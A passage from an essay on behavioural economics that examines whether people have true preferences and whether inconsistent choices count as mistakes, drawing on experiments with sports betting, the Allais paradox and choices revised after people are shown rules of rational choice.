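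Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack was due at the same time of day. Hungry people probably pay more attention to how filling a snack is than people who have just eaten, which would explain both groups' choices equally well. Infante and colleagues observe that, once we know how attention affects choice, calling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to the explanation. Sunstein and Thaler's condition of "full attention" doesn't identify the correct choice either, because a worker could attend fully to both her health and her hunger and still have to decide how much each should count.

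Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Thaler and Sunstein use this division in *Nudge*. System 2 isn't necessarily an inner rational agent, because slow thinking need not produce a complete ranking of options. Infante and colleagues note that System 1 evolved much earlier than System 2, so we should expect it to be able to produce reasonably successful behaviour unaided. Kahneman describes System 2 as giving support when System 1 runs into difficulty. We can't assume that a system that evolved to help with decisions can make all of them by itself.

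People who discover through deliberate thought that their preferences are inconsistent may still not know how to make them consistent. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, consider someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If she has a strict preference each time, at least one of the three must change to make her ranking transitive, but transitivity doesn't determine which. To call one of the choices a mistake, an economist would have to find something that went wrong when the person made it. Dietrich and colleagues also discuss the philosopher John Broome's more general doubt about whether someone who believes that rationality requires consistency can reason from that belief to consistent preferences. They think people can sometimes reach consistency through other kinds of reasoning, but not in a way that would entitle an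 economist to correct other people's choices.

### Is it the same cake?

The argument so far assumes that Joe's choices are inconsistent, which the economist Michael Bacharach questioned. Joe may think of one day's options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and the next day's as "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". He prefers the cake on the first day and the apple on the second, which is not a contradiction, because he has compared four different things. He contradicts himself only if the cake at the front is the same thing as the cake at the back. According to Bacharach, decision theory has "no unproblematically given 'same things'". If so, SuperReasoner could have a definite preference for the cake one day and for the apple the next without breaking any of the theory's rules.

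But we can't let people divide up their options however they like, or nobody would ever be inconsistent. Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), suggests treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The dinner guest's last apple counts as different because taking it would be rude. The two cakes might also be different if Joe had to lean across another customer to reach the back of the counter, but otherwise they are the same.

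Broome's rule seems sensible, but we can apply it only if we already know which preferences are rational. An economist who tested Joe's preferences for consistency to find out which were rational would therefore be reasoning in a circle. The rule also doesn't fill the gaps in anyone's ranking. Even if we all agree that the cake is the same cake wherever it sits, SuperReasoner may have no view about whether it is better than fruit.

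### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that we can identify some true preferences without supposing that anyone has an inner rational agent. In his example, as Infante and colleagues report it, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these facts about the actual Joe to show that he values health and appearance more than sweets. If so, Joe has a true preference for fruit.

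Infante and colleagues answer by describing Joe in more detail. He cares about his health, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place in life for being spontaneous. He thinks the cake is worth it when he is hungry in the cafeteria, but regrets it when he looks at his waistline in the mirror after a meal. If he had found that he hadn't brought enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. If we asked Joe whether he is more truly himself in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror, his answer might well depend on where he was when we asked.

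This is a good reply, but Hausman may have had a different Joe in mind. Some people think, even as they reach for the cake, that they would do better to have the fruit. They make the same judgement then as they do later in front of the mirror, but they act against it. We can say that they act against their own preference without assuming any hidden power of reasoning, and Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts that failures of self-control may be an exception to his criticism. How much of preference purification survives therefore depends partly on how many customers are like this, which we can't learn from an imaginary example. We can't learn it from regret either, because both kinds of customer feel regret in front of the mirror.

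Hausman has since moved towards his critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) compares Gertrude, who drinks poisoned wine in *Hamlet*, with a nearly diabetic friend who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse. Gertrude has a false belief about her wine, as Ron does about his medicine, whereas the friend knew what was in the mousse. The next morning she says she wishes she had more self-control, and she may believe that refusing the second helping would have expressed her real values. But Hausman allows that she may really be a repressed epicure who has not got over an ascetic upbringing.

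He now thinks that economists who "purify" preferences like hers are inventing a ranking rather than correcting an existing one. He still thinks cafeterias should put healthy food where people will see it, because doing so is likely to benefit many customers and will do little harm. He bases this on general rules about what is prudent, not on any claim about people's hidden preferences.

### Consistency without a reasoner

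We can also define true preferences without mentioning reasoning. To do this, we take all of Joe's beliefs, intentions and preferences, make the smallest changes that would remove the conflicts between them, and see what he would then prefer. This doesn't assume that some process inside Joe has already produced the result, just as correcting the spelling in a letter doesn't assume that some part of the writer already spells perfectly.

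Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes he must choose the fruit to do so, but he intends to have the cake. He could resolve the conflict either by choosing the fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. If neither change is smaller than the other, there are two equally good candidates for Joe's true preferences, one favoring the fruit and the other the cake.

An economist who regards preferences as evidence of welfare can break the tie with other evidence, such as the fact that good health usually benefits people. But if welfare consists in satisfying preferences, there is no other evidence of this kind. This way of defending true preferences avoids the inner rational agent, but it works much better on Hausman's evidential view and relies on some knowledge of what is good for people in general.

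### Making up one's mind

Bernheim doubts that people already have a ranking in their heads. At a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased about his work, enjoying a glass of wine and itching from a mosquito bite, without any sense of how well off he is overall. He weighs these things against one another only when he must make a choice or someone asks him how he is. Psychologists call preferences that people form in this way "constructed."

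How Bernheim weighs the different parts of his experience may depend on what happens to be on his mind. He may still choose fairly consistently, but only because he tends to weigh them in much the same way each time. He concludes that true preferences are fictions that may be useful in economic models but that nobody should take literally. Even direct judgements, such as Norma's ranking of apples and pears, may vary with context.

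If this is how preferences work, it isn't obvious what someone could be getting wrong when she chooses inconsistently. Thoma presents this as a dilemma. True preferences might be actual states of mind, but then everyone who chooses inconsistently would be acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. Or they might be the preferences that a person would have under ideal conditions, but then we may learn little from them about her interests as she is. For example, if you already knew everything that anyone has published, you might have no wish to read or learn, but it doesn't follow that reading isn't in your interest now.

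Thoma suggests starting instead from a person's desires about the features of her options, such as how healthy, tasty or expensive a snack is. Her preference for one snack over another is then a conclusion about which better serves those desires. She can be wrong about that by her own standards, as Norma was about the boxes.

But a person's desires may be too vague to give a complete ranking of her options. Suppose a customer has to choose between a snack that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one that is cheap and healthy but bland. She wants her snacks to be healthy, tasty and cheap, but these desires may not be precise enough to make one of the three best. Thoma finds it highly plausible that this often happens.

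### How much of a ranking is left?

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that allows for gaps in a person's preferences. The economist first discards any choices that rest on a misunderstanding. She then counts one option as better for someone than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices differ across contexts, she doesn't try to decide which was right.

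Suppose a student values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and at $7.12 as a seller. Under this method, those figures are the lower and upper limits of what the mug is worth to her. If a city could supply mugs for $2 each, giving her one would benefit her more than spending the money on something else she valued at $2. If mugs cost $8, giving her the money would be better. At $5, the method gives no answer. That seems right, and it doesn't require her to have a hidden valuation of the mug. But the method also gives no answer about cake and fruit if Joe's choice between them depends only on how they are displayed on the counter, so it gives the cafeteria director no guidance in the case Sunstein and Thaler used to introduce the problem.

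Sugden agrees that this way of handling inconsistent choices needs no inner rational agent. He is more suspicious of the earlier step, in which the economist decides which choices rest on misunderstandings. Bernheim and two colleagues ran an experiment in which people valued the same investment twice, once when told the sum it would eventually pay and once when told its rate of return. If someone gave two different values and didn't understand compound interest, the experimenters took the value she gave when told the sum as correct. Sugden objects that these are two ways of describing the same thing, like two languages, and that an ordinary investor may never translate one into the other.

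The objection seems right about some investors and wrong about others. If $100 grows at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it becomes about $197. An investor who expects $170, because she added $7 for each year and forgot compound interest, has a false belief and would surely want to know. Another investor may think that 7 per cent sounds good but have no idea what the investment will pay. She might also welcome the information, but her valuation doesn't rest on a false belief about the payout, because she has no belief about what it will be.

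Sugden also doubts that desires are more stable than preferences, writing that "context-dependence goes all the way down". A hungry person may sincerely think that pleasure matters more, as well as giving it more weight when she chooses. If he is right, people's rankings will have more gaps than Thoma allows for, but much of each ranking may remain. For example, hardly anyone would prefer to pay more for the same electricity, whether hungry or not.

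We could also drop the requirement that true preferences be the same in every context. In *Permissible preference purification*, Abrahamson (2023) argues that economists can keep using true preferences as their standard if they find out why a person's choices vary, because the reason determines whether they may correct the variation. Suppose one customer takes cake because he didn't see the fruit behind the till, while another sees both and finds the one in front more appealing. We can reasonably say that the first customer would have been better off with the fruit, if he always takes it when he notices it. We can say only that the second customer's preference changes when the food moves. It is an open question whether such preferences are evidence about his welfare or whether economists can ignore them, and *The view from manywhere* describes this as a major challenge for normative economics.

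Some economists may still need a complete ranking to finish a calculation. Infante and colleagues don't object to constructing one, so long as nobody treats it as a discovery about the person. They compare it to fitting real data to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has exactly one home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so a researcher has to assign them one more or less arbitrarily, but she doesn't claim to have found out where they really live. An economist could likewise assign Joe a preference for fruit, provided she didn't claim that he had preferred it all along.

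## Is acting against rational choice theory always a mistake?

Suppose, despite these doubts, that we each have complete and consistent true preferences. We would still need an argument that departing from rational choice theory is a mistake. Lecouteux thinks behavioural economists have never properly given one. He traces their habit of calling such departures mistakes to Pareto's model of the rational chooser, which Pareto built for a much narrower purpose.

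### Logical and non-logical action

Pareto called an action logical if its means fit its end both in the mind of the person acting and in fact, as judged by people who know more. He called all other actions non-logical. In one of his examples, Greek sailors both rowed and sacrificed to Poseidon. They thought of both as ways of getting across the sea, but only the rowing moved the ship, so the sacrifice was non-logical. An action can also work without the person intending it to, as when people wash before meals only because their religion requires it and so protect themselves from disease.

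A non-logical action need not violate rational choice theory. The sailor's mistake is a false belief about the sea, and he may still consistently prefer safe voyages to shipwrecks.

Pareto thought that people often act non-logically, and much of his work is about how they do it. As an economist, though, he studied the logical actions that people repeat to get what they want. He reasoned that someone who buys a food for the first time may buy too much, but will partly correct the error next time and eventually buy exactly what he needs. Pareto described the buyer at that point. This is a sensible way to study the demand for bread, but it gives us no reason to expect people to choose well when they take out a mortgage or pick a pension, which most of us do only a few times. *Vilfredo Pareto's Theory of Action* treats logical and non-logical action as two kinds of rationality that people show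 in different environments, and recommends this approach over behavioural economics.

Pareto also regarded economic man as only one part of a real person, who has religious and moral parts as well. In an example Lecouteux borrows from Pierre Demeulenaere, a Muslim who wants a prayer mat looks for the lowest price, so his goal is religious and his way of reaching it is economic. But if the same man refuses on religious grounds to lend his savings at interest, he gives up money he could easily earn. Pareto didn't make clear how the parts fit together in such a case, but few people would say the man had made a mistake.

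### From description to norm

Pareto meant all this as description. According to Lecouteux, economists came to define their subject as the science of logical actions and then applied it to more and more of life. When people did not behave as the model predicted, many economists blamed the people rather than their own use of the model beyond the conditions it was meant for. In 1979, for example, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky wrote of anomalies in people's preferences, a term that suggests normal preferences obey the theory.

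Pareto had seen other scholars do something similar. In *Rationalization of Non-logical Conduct*, a chapter of *The Mind and Society* (1916), he observes that logical conduct is much easier to theorise about, because we can work out what a logical person would do by reasoning alone, whereas a theory of non-logical conduct requires a huge number of facts. He also observes that scholars like to explain what ought to be. He says of the writer who insists that all conduct be logical, "From the scientific laboratory he steps over into the pulpit." Some scholars, he notes, dismiss non-logical actions as superstitions that have no place in a well-ordered society.

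Lecouteux offers his history only as a probable explanation, and even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the norm is wrong. Economists may have arrived at a good standard by accident. But they can't derive it from Pareto, so they need another argument for it. Lecouteux accepts that such an argument exists in cases like the energy tariff, but doubts that one exists in general.

### Sarah and her team

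Lecouteux imagines Sarah, who supports her local football team and is sad when it loses. Betting against the team would work like insurance, because she would receive some money whenever it lost. Lecouteux concludes that anyone who wants to help Sarah satisfy her true preferences, which concern both the team's results and her finances, should encourage her to make this bet. Yet he thinks it implausible that fans would accept such a policy. If they bet at all, they are more likely to back their own team. The fans' preferences may well be incoherent, but Lecouteux says we should not call the incoherence a mistake if the fans are "perfectly fine with them". Some people might claim the right to act irrationally.

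The insurance may not be worth buying. Suppose the team has an even chance of winning, and Sarah can bet £20 against it at even odds. If the team loses, she is sad but £20 richer, and if it wins, she is happy but £20 poorer. The bet helps her only if £20 does her more good when she is sad than when she is happy. If money is equally useful to her either way, the bet only adds risk, and she can decline it without departing from rational choice theory. A bet that costs nothing is a better test, because she can't lose money by accepting it.

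### Turning down free money

In *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016) offered fans of American college teams bets against their own team. The fans staked nothing and would receive $5 of real money if their team lost. In two studies, more than 45 per cent of them refused.

Overconfidence doesn't explain this very well, since even a fan who is sure his team will win loses nothing by accepting. The researchers also designed some of their bets to rule it out. A week before the 2000 presidential election, they asked more than 100 business students at the University of Chicago to bet on the result, and matched the payoffs to each student's own view of the odds. In The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*, Morewedge gives the example of a student who thought Al Gore had a 75 per cent chance of winning. She could choose between $10 if Gore won and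 $30 if George W. Bush won. By her own estimate, both bets were worth $7.50 on average (0.75 × $10 and 0.25 × $30), so her confidence in Gore gave her no reason to expect more money from backing him.

*Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that Morewedge and colleagues also found no evidence that fans were superstitious or morally opposed to profiting from suffering. Fans were quite willing to bet on the misery of rival supporters. Describing the bet as insurance didn't change their minds. The researchers concluded that fans refuse to bet against their team because doing so would signal to themselves that they were not really loyal. Fans readily accepted bets that had no bearing on their loyalty, and they were more willing to bet against their own team when the reward was larger.

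Unlike Sarah, roughly half of the college fans took the $5, and *An investigation of highly identified fans who bet against their favorite teams* (Agha and Tyler, 2016) examines devoted supporters who do hedge this way. Still, a large minority of the college fans gave up free money, and an economist who looked only at the money would have to say they chose badly.

### Loyalty as a preference

If the fans care about loyalty, however, their true preferences already include it. A fan who refuses the bet is choosing between $5 with the feeling that he has betrayed his team and no money with a clear conscience. If he prefers the clear conscience, he is no more irrational than the man who won't lend at interest. Lecouteux can say that Sarah should bet against her team only because he counts its results and her winnings among her preferences and leaves out her loyalty. If we include her loyalty,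 what she does doesn't conflict with what she truly prefers, so her case gives us no reason to reject the standard.

This reply would be too easy if economists could invent a new value whenever someone's choices didn't fit the theory. But here the refusals aren't the only evidence that fans value loyalty. Their reluctance goes away when a bet doesn't suggest disloyalty, and they will give up some loyalty if the price is high enough.

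In *The Price of Identity*, Donkor, Götte and colleagues (2023) asked football fans in Kenya and the UK to judge teams' chances during the 2021/22 Premier League season and to bet on matches, some involving their own team. The fans overestimated their own team's chances by 10 to 18 per cent, and put about 20 per cent more of their budget on it than on neutral teams. Overoptimism accounted for 30 to 44 per cent of this extra betting, and reluctance to bet against their team accounted for the rest. This reluctance was equivalent to valuing each pound won from their team's defeat at only 73 to 83 pence.

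Anyone who wants to satisfy these fans' true preferences should correct their optimism but not their reluctance to profit from their team's defeat. Correcting the optimism may be hard, since fans remained too optimistic even when they saw professional oddsmakers' forecasts, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The project's page at UniDistance, a Swiss university, counts the reluctance among the "identity-driven distortions" that it estimates cause a welfare loss of 0.5 to 2.7 per cent of betting budgets. But the reluctance is a distortion only if loyalty shouldn't count, and betting experiments can't establish whether it should.

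A fan's refusal might still be a mistake if he turns down the bet only because he expects to feel terrible about taking it. Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Does it Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win*, tested such expectations during the 2018 World Cup, with 94 participants at the University of Warwick who supported England. Before each of six England matches, they gave every participant £3. Some could keep the money or bet it as they liked, while others found that a coin toss had already placed their £3 on England or on its opponent. When participants had a free choice, they bet on England 53 per cent of the time and on its opponent only 17 per cent of the time. All of them rated their happiness before and after the match, on a scale from 1 to 7, and predicted how they would feel if England won or lost. The averages for two of the groups were:

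| Bet | England's result | Before the match | Predicted | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose England | Won | 5.16 | 6.07 | 5.21 |
| Chose England | Lost | 4.95 | 3.07 | 4.53 |
| Assigned the opponent | Won | 5.26 | 4.95 | 5.44 |
| Assigned the opponent | Lost | 5.66 | 4.89 | 5.39 |

Participants with a bet against England expected to be less happy even if England won, but when it did win, they were no less happy than before. This suggests that fans exaggerate how bad they will feel about being disloyal. Kossuth and colleagues also conclude that fans underestimate how much it hurts to lose a bet on their own team, but on average, fans who backed England expected a defeat to make them far more miserable than it did, which should have made them keener to hedge. The samples were small, and in one version of the analysis, an England defeat lowered happiness about as much among those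 assigned to bet against England as among those who chose to back it.

Refusing the bet can be a mistake for one fan and not for another. A fan who refuses only to spare himself guilt is mistaken if he wouldn't in fact feel guilty, because he doesn't need to refuse to avoid it. A fan who refuses because he thinks supporters should stand by their team isn't making that mistake, since his reason doesn't depend on how happy he would be later.

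### What counts as a mistake?

The simplest definition of a mistake, breaking a rule of rational choice theory, is a poor one because the rules don't show which of two conflicting choices is wrong. It also misses people who are consistently wrong, such as a household that misreads its energy bill every year and always picks the more expensive tariff.

Many economists implicitly define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this can easily become circular, because they also infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

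His own definition starts from a case he and Rangel described. American visitors to London are often injured because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If you pull one of them out of the path of a bus, he will thank you. Bernheim thinks a choice like this is a mistake because the pedestrian has misunderstood his options, given the information he already has, and would choose differently if he understood them. Both conditions matter. Norma misremembered what was in the yellow box, but she would still have made the right choice if she had liked pears better than apples.

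This definition resembles Pareto's second test. The sailor's sacrifice to Poseidon would also count as a mistake, provided he had the information to know better and would skip the sacrifice if he understood that it did nothing. A fan who overrates his team's chances may be making a mistake too, but one who understands the bet and refuses it out of loyalty is not.

Bernheim doesn't accept regret as proof of a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may only have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten that the yellow box contained pears and would otherwise have picked the red one, we can identify the mistake.

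Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, agrees that people sometimes make mistakes of this kind. His example is a British shop that orders shoes without realising that the manufacturer uses American sizes. But he suspects that people more often choose inconsistently without either choice being wrong, and he calls the assumption that one of them must be wrong the "error error". For example, someone may pay a lot for certainty because it frees her from worry, but take the bigger gamble when every option is risky. A cafeteria customer may prefer whatever is at the front of the counter because it seems fresher.

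These are good reasons not to jump to conclusions about other people's choices, but they work in the same way as loyalty did. If the food at the front really is fresher, the customer has a reason to choose it, and his choices are consistent once we describe them fully. If it only looks fresher, he has a false belief, and Bernheim might well call his choice a mistake. In both cases, we defend or criticise the customer by asking what his reasons are. Oliver also allows that a person's reasons may be too obscure for anyone to articulate, including her. This is surely true of some choices, but she could still be wrong, even if that would be hard to show.

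Oliver would still restrict some attempts to influence choices even when the chooser makes no obvious error. For example, a shopkeeper might place full-price biscuits beside discounted ones because the comparison makes the discounted ones sell better. Oliver thinks governments may sometimes regulate tricks like this. He objects to the shopkeeper's manipulation, so he doesn't need to show that anyone bought the wrong biscuits.

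### People who disown what they do

Addiction is a much better case for the view that we often act against our true preferences. A man may know exactly what heroin is doing to him, hate it, pay for treatment, and still take the drug. He hasn't misunderstood his options in any ordinary sense, so we might also count a choice as a mistake if the person who makes it disowns it.

Bernheim tries to bring addiction under his own definition instead. He and Rangel cite research on a dopamine system that learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive drugs make this system exaggerate the connection, so when an addict sees something he associates with the drug, his brain overestimates the reward to come. This may well be how addiction works, but an addict can sometimes tell you accurately how little he will enjoy the next dose. In that case he doesn't believe the dopamine system's false forecast, and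 it seems more natural to say that he is doing something he rejects.

With this approach, it is hard to tell when someone has really disowned a choice. Oliver notes that smokers may say they want to quit because they think the interviewer wants to hear it, or because they forget what they enjoy about smoking when they reflect on it. Retired people who wish they had saved more may likewise have forgotten what they wanted when they were young. Asking people to choose in advance doesn't settle the matter either. If a drinker locks away Friday's wine on Monday and wants it back on Friday, we still don't know which day he is right. Bernheim similarly regards people's choice of how they will face a decision as just one more choice.

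The heroin user is different because he disowns his drug use before, during and after it. He may never think the drug is worth it, so we don't have to decide which of his judgements to trust. Few people who spend too much or eat too much cake are like this. Bernheim accepts the medical consensus that addiction is a problem, but he warns economists not to treat every preference for the present as an addiction. Many cultures value living in the moment, and he wonders whether economists who favour the long-term view are just successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

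### Who can overrule Sarah?

Loyalty explains why Sarah refuses to bet against her team, so we need a different example to find a real departure from rational choice theory. Suppose a friend offers her £5 if her team loses. She refuses when he calls it a bet and accepts when he calls it insurance. (Calling the bet insurance made no difference to the fans in Morewedge and colleagues' studies.) She understands that the two offers are identical, and she doesn't think the word matters. When her friend points out the inconsistency, she laughs and says she would do the same again.

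Sarah has no false belief, and she doesn't disown either choice. She is mistaken only if breaking the rules is itself a mistake. Her friend could remind her that she likes having money and that she gave up a chance of £5 by refusing. This is a fair point that would persuade many people, but Sarah already knows it. If she has thought about it calmly and still doesn't mind, it is hard to see whose judgement could overrule hers, especially as Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off as judged by themselves. She may also already meet Harsanyi's conditions for a true preference. An economist could define true preferences as consistent, which would mean that at least one of her answers doesn't express hers, but this wouldn't show that consistency would be good for her.

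Someone who takes Hausman's evidential view can say that Sarah would be better off with the chance of £5, whatever she thinks. It would be odd to deny that money is useful. But this criticism relies on the value of money and would apply just as well if she refused the offer every time.

Lecouteux's appeal to a right to act irrationally doesn't settle the question either, since Sarah can have the right to decide and still decide badly. Nor does Sugden's suggestion that we can think of a person as responsible for all her choices, consistent or not. Sarah may be entitled to ignore her inconsistency and still be worse off because of it. Anyone who thinks she is worse off should be able to explain how the inconsistency harms her.

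## Do people reject their own inconsistencies, and do they lose by them?

Sarah, who laughs at her inconsistency and says she would do the same again, is an imaginary example. Since the 1960s, experimenters have shown real people where their choices break a rule of rational choice and asked whether they want to change those choices. People who do are admitting a mistake by their own standards. Other researchers have studied whether inconsistent people end up worse off than consistent ones.

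### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage went to a conference in Paris to present a theory of how rational people choose between gambles. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to imagine two choices:

- In the first, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 offers a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
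- In the second, Gamble 3 offers an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 offers a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing.

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Many people do the same, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune but would accept a slightly smaller chance of winning for a much bigger prize. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox, because it conflicts with expected utility theory, which Savage had come to Paris to defend. On that theory, a rational person multiplies the value she places on each prize by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the gamble with the highest total. Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0 to her, $500,000 is worth 1, and $2,500,000 is worth v. No value of v fits both choices. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v is less than 1.1. But if she prefers Gamble 4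 to Gamble 3, then 0.1v > 0.11, so v is more than 1.1.

Savage's choices broke a rule called independence, under which people choosing between two gambles should ignore whatever the gambles have in common. The choices didn't form a cycle, since someone with a complete and transitive ranking of all four gambles could make them.

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct how Savage talked himself out of his second answer. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

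| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, his choice of gamble would make no difference in either situation. So he only had to think about tickets 1 to 11, which offered the same choice in both situations, between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his first answer, but wrote that in changing it he had "corrected an error".

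Savage looked at the choice in a new way and found that he wanted something different, rather than forcing his preferences into line because he thought rational people must be consistent. But if he had thought about tickets 1 to 11 and preferred the chance of $2,500,000, he would have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. As Infante and colleagues point out, expected utility theory permits either pair of choices and favours neither.

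It is also debatable whether the table is the better way to look at the gambles, because the table makes it easy to overlook that Gamble 1 is certain. Someone who picks Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 will know that she gave up a certain half a million dollars. If she picks Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1, she may find the loss much easier to bear, because she was likely to get nothing with either gamble.

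### Who accepts Savage's argument?

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, put similar choices to 29 people, with no real money at stake. Those who broke the independence rule then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common response. Oliver takes this as a sign that people who place a special value on certainty often do so deliberately.

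The sample was tiny, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, cite a more recent replication that supports the finding. In that experiment, 147 students in Germany chose between gambles for real money. About 41 per cent broke the rule both before and after reading an argument, but many students changed their choices. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 switched to following it after reading Savage's case. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his.

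If a student reads Savage's argument and says she now sees her mistake, we should be careful about concluding that her true preferences obey the independence rule, because she might have been just as impressed by the opposing argument.

In another inconsistency, people often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet when asked what each is worth. The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein explained the inconsistency to some of these people, and Oliver reports that most of them also did not want to change their answers.

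### Choosing the rules first

People might change a choice out of embarrassment when an expert explains why it was irrational. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by letting people adopt rules before they made any choices. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, saw six rules, including transitivity, as simple diagrams with coloured circles for gambles. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to determine a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves. Their answers could affect their pay.

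On average, about 85 per cent of participants selected each rule. They then chose between real gambles that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules when facing them. Participants followed the rules they had selected no more often than the rules they had not. They broke the selected rules 30 per cent of the time and the others 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

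Finally, the researchers showed participants each case in which they had broken a rule they had selected. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. In 47 per cent of the 468 cases, they changed their choices to fit the rule. In 13 per cent they gave up the rule, and in 37 per cent they changed nothing. The results varied a great deal between rules (a few cases fit none of the columns):

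| Rule | Changed choices to fit (%) | Gave up the rule (%) | Changed nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when asked again | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Don't switch between two gambles because a third is removed | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence (a variant of independence) | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance (pick a gamble with better chances at every prize level) | 29 | 21 | 49 |

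Someone who accepts transitivity, violates it, and then revises her choices to satisfy it has acknowledged a mistake. This is good evidence for treating her true preferences as transitive. It is much weaker evidence that they satisfy independence, and it is no evidence about the preferences of participants who left their choices unchanged.

The last column is hard to interpret. Participants who changed nothing may have thought that a good rule can have exceptions, or they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 to choose without the rule, they left 33 per cent of inconsistencies unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last, which suggests that many were tired. Dominance does surprisingly badly, given that more people chose it than any other rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three rules at the bottom of the table all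 involve mixing gambles together, so participants may not have understood how they had broken them.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball studied reconsideration without showing people any general rules. They asked 596 students at Cornell University how they would invest for retirement, describing the same decision in different ways, and then pointed out where the answers conflicted. On average, the revised answers fitted expected utility theory better, with one exception related to regret. The choices were hypothetical, but people planning for retirement might well want this kind of help.

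### Were people trying to please the experimenter?

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether participants were accepting rules just to be agreeable. Alongside each real rule, they offered its opposite, such as a rule that anyone who picks A over B and B over C will pick C over A. Participants who were just being agreeable should have accepted the opposite rules too, but these were selected only about 10 per cent of the time. When participants did select an opposite rule and then broke it, they changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for the real rules.

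A wish to please therefore can't explain all the revisions, although 20 per cent is a lot for rules that make no sense. The researchers also ran an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence. Three-quarters of them selected the real rule and a quarter selected its opposite. But when they had broken a rule they selected, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, whether it was the real rule or its opposite. Participants who did badly on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to give up the rule, while those who did well were about equally likely to do either. If revising showed that people had thought the matter through, we would expect the more reflective participants to do more of it.

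Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. Participants were reliably more willing to revise towards the real rule than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about removing a third gamble. The reanalysis found no clear difference for the other four, but some of these comparisons had very little data, since participants broke the opposites of two of the rules only seven or eight times in total. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about the third gamble in a new online experiment with 451 Americans, and confirmed the original result with smaller effects.

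The silly rules may also have made the real ones look better than they are. Herweg and colleagues raise this worry, and add that the original experiment displayed the gambles in a way that didn't show why anyone might want to break a rule. In one of their own pairs, the first gamble offers a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9, and the second offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. The first is better by the dominance rule, but a single random number decides both gambles, and whenever the second would have paid €30, the first pays nothing. Someone who hates missing out might therefore prefer the second.

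Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the silly rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and let all participants revise both their choices and their decisions about the rules, even if they had never adopted a rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant endorsed the rule in the end and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she rejected the rule in the end and still broke it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70 per cent were intentional. The figure was 73 per cent for transitivity but only 45 per cent for dominance.

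Much of the gap between these numbers and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from which people the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share fell to 43 per cent for transitivity and 13 per cent for dominance. Leaving out people who reject a rule is a reasonable way to test whether those who accept it break it by mistake, but a poor way to estimate how many people accept it.

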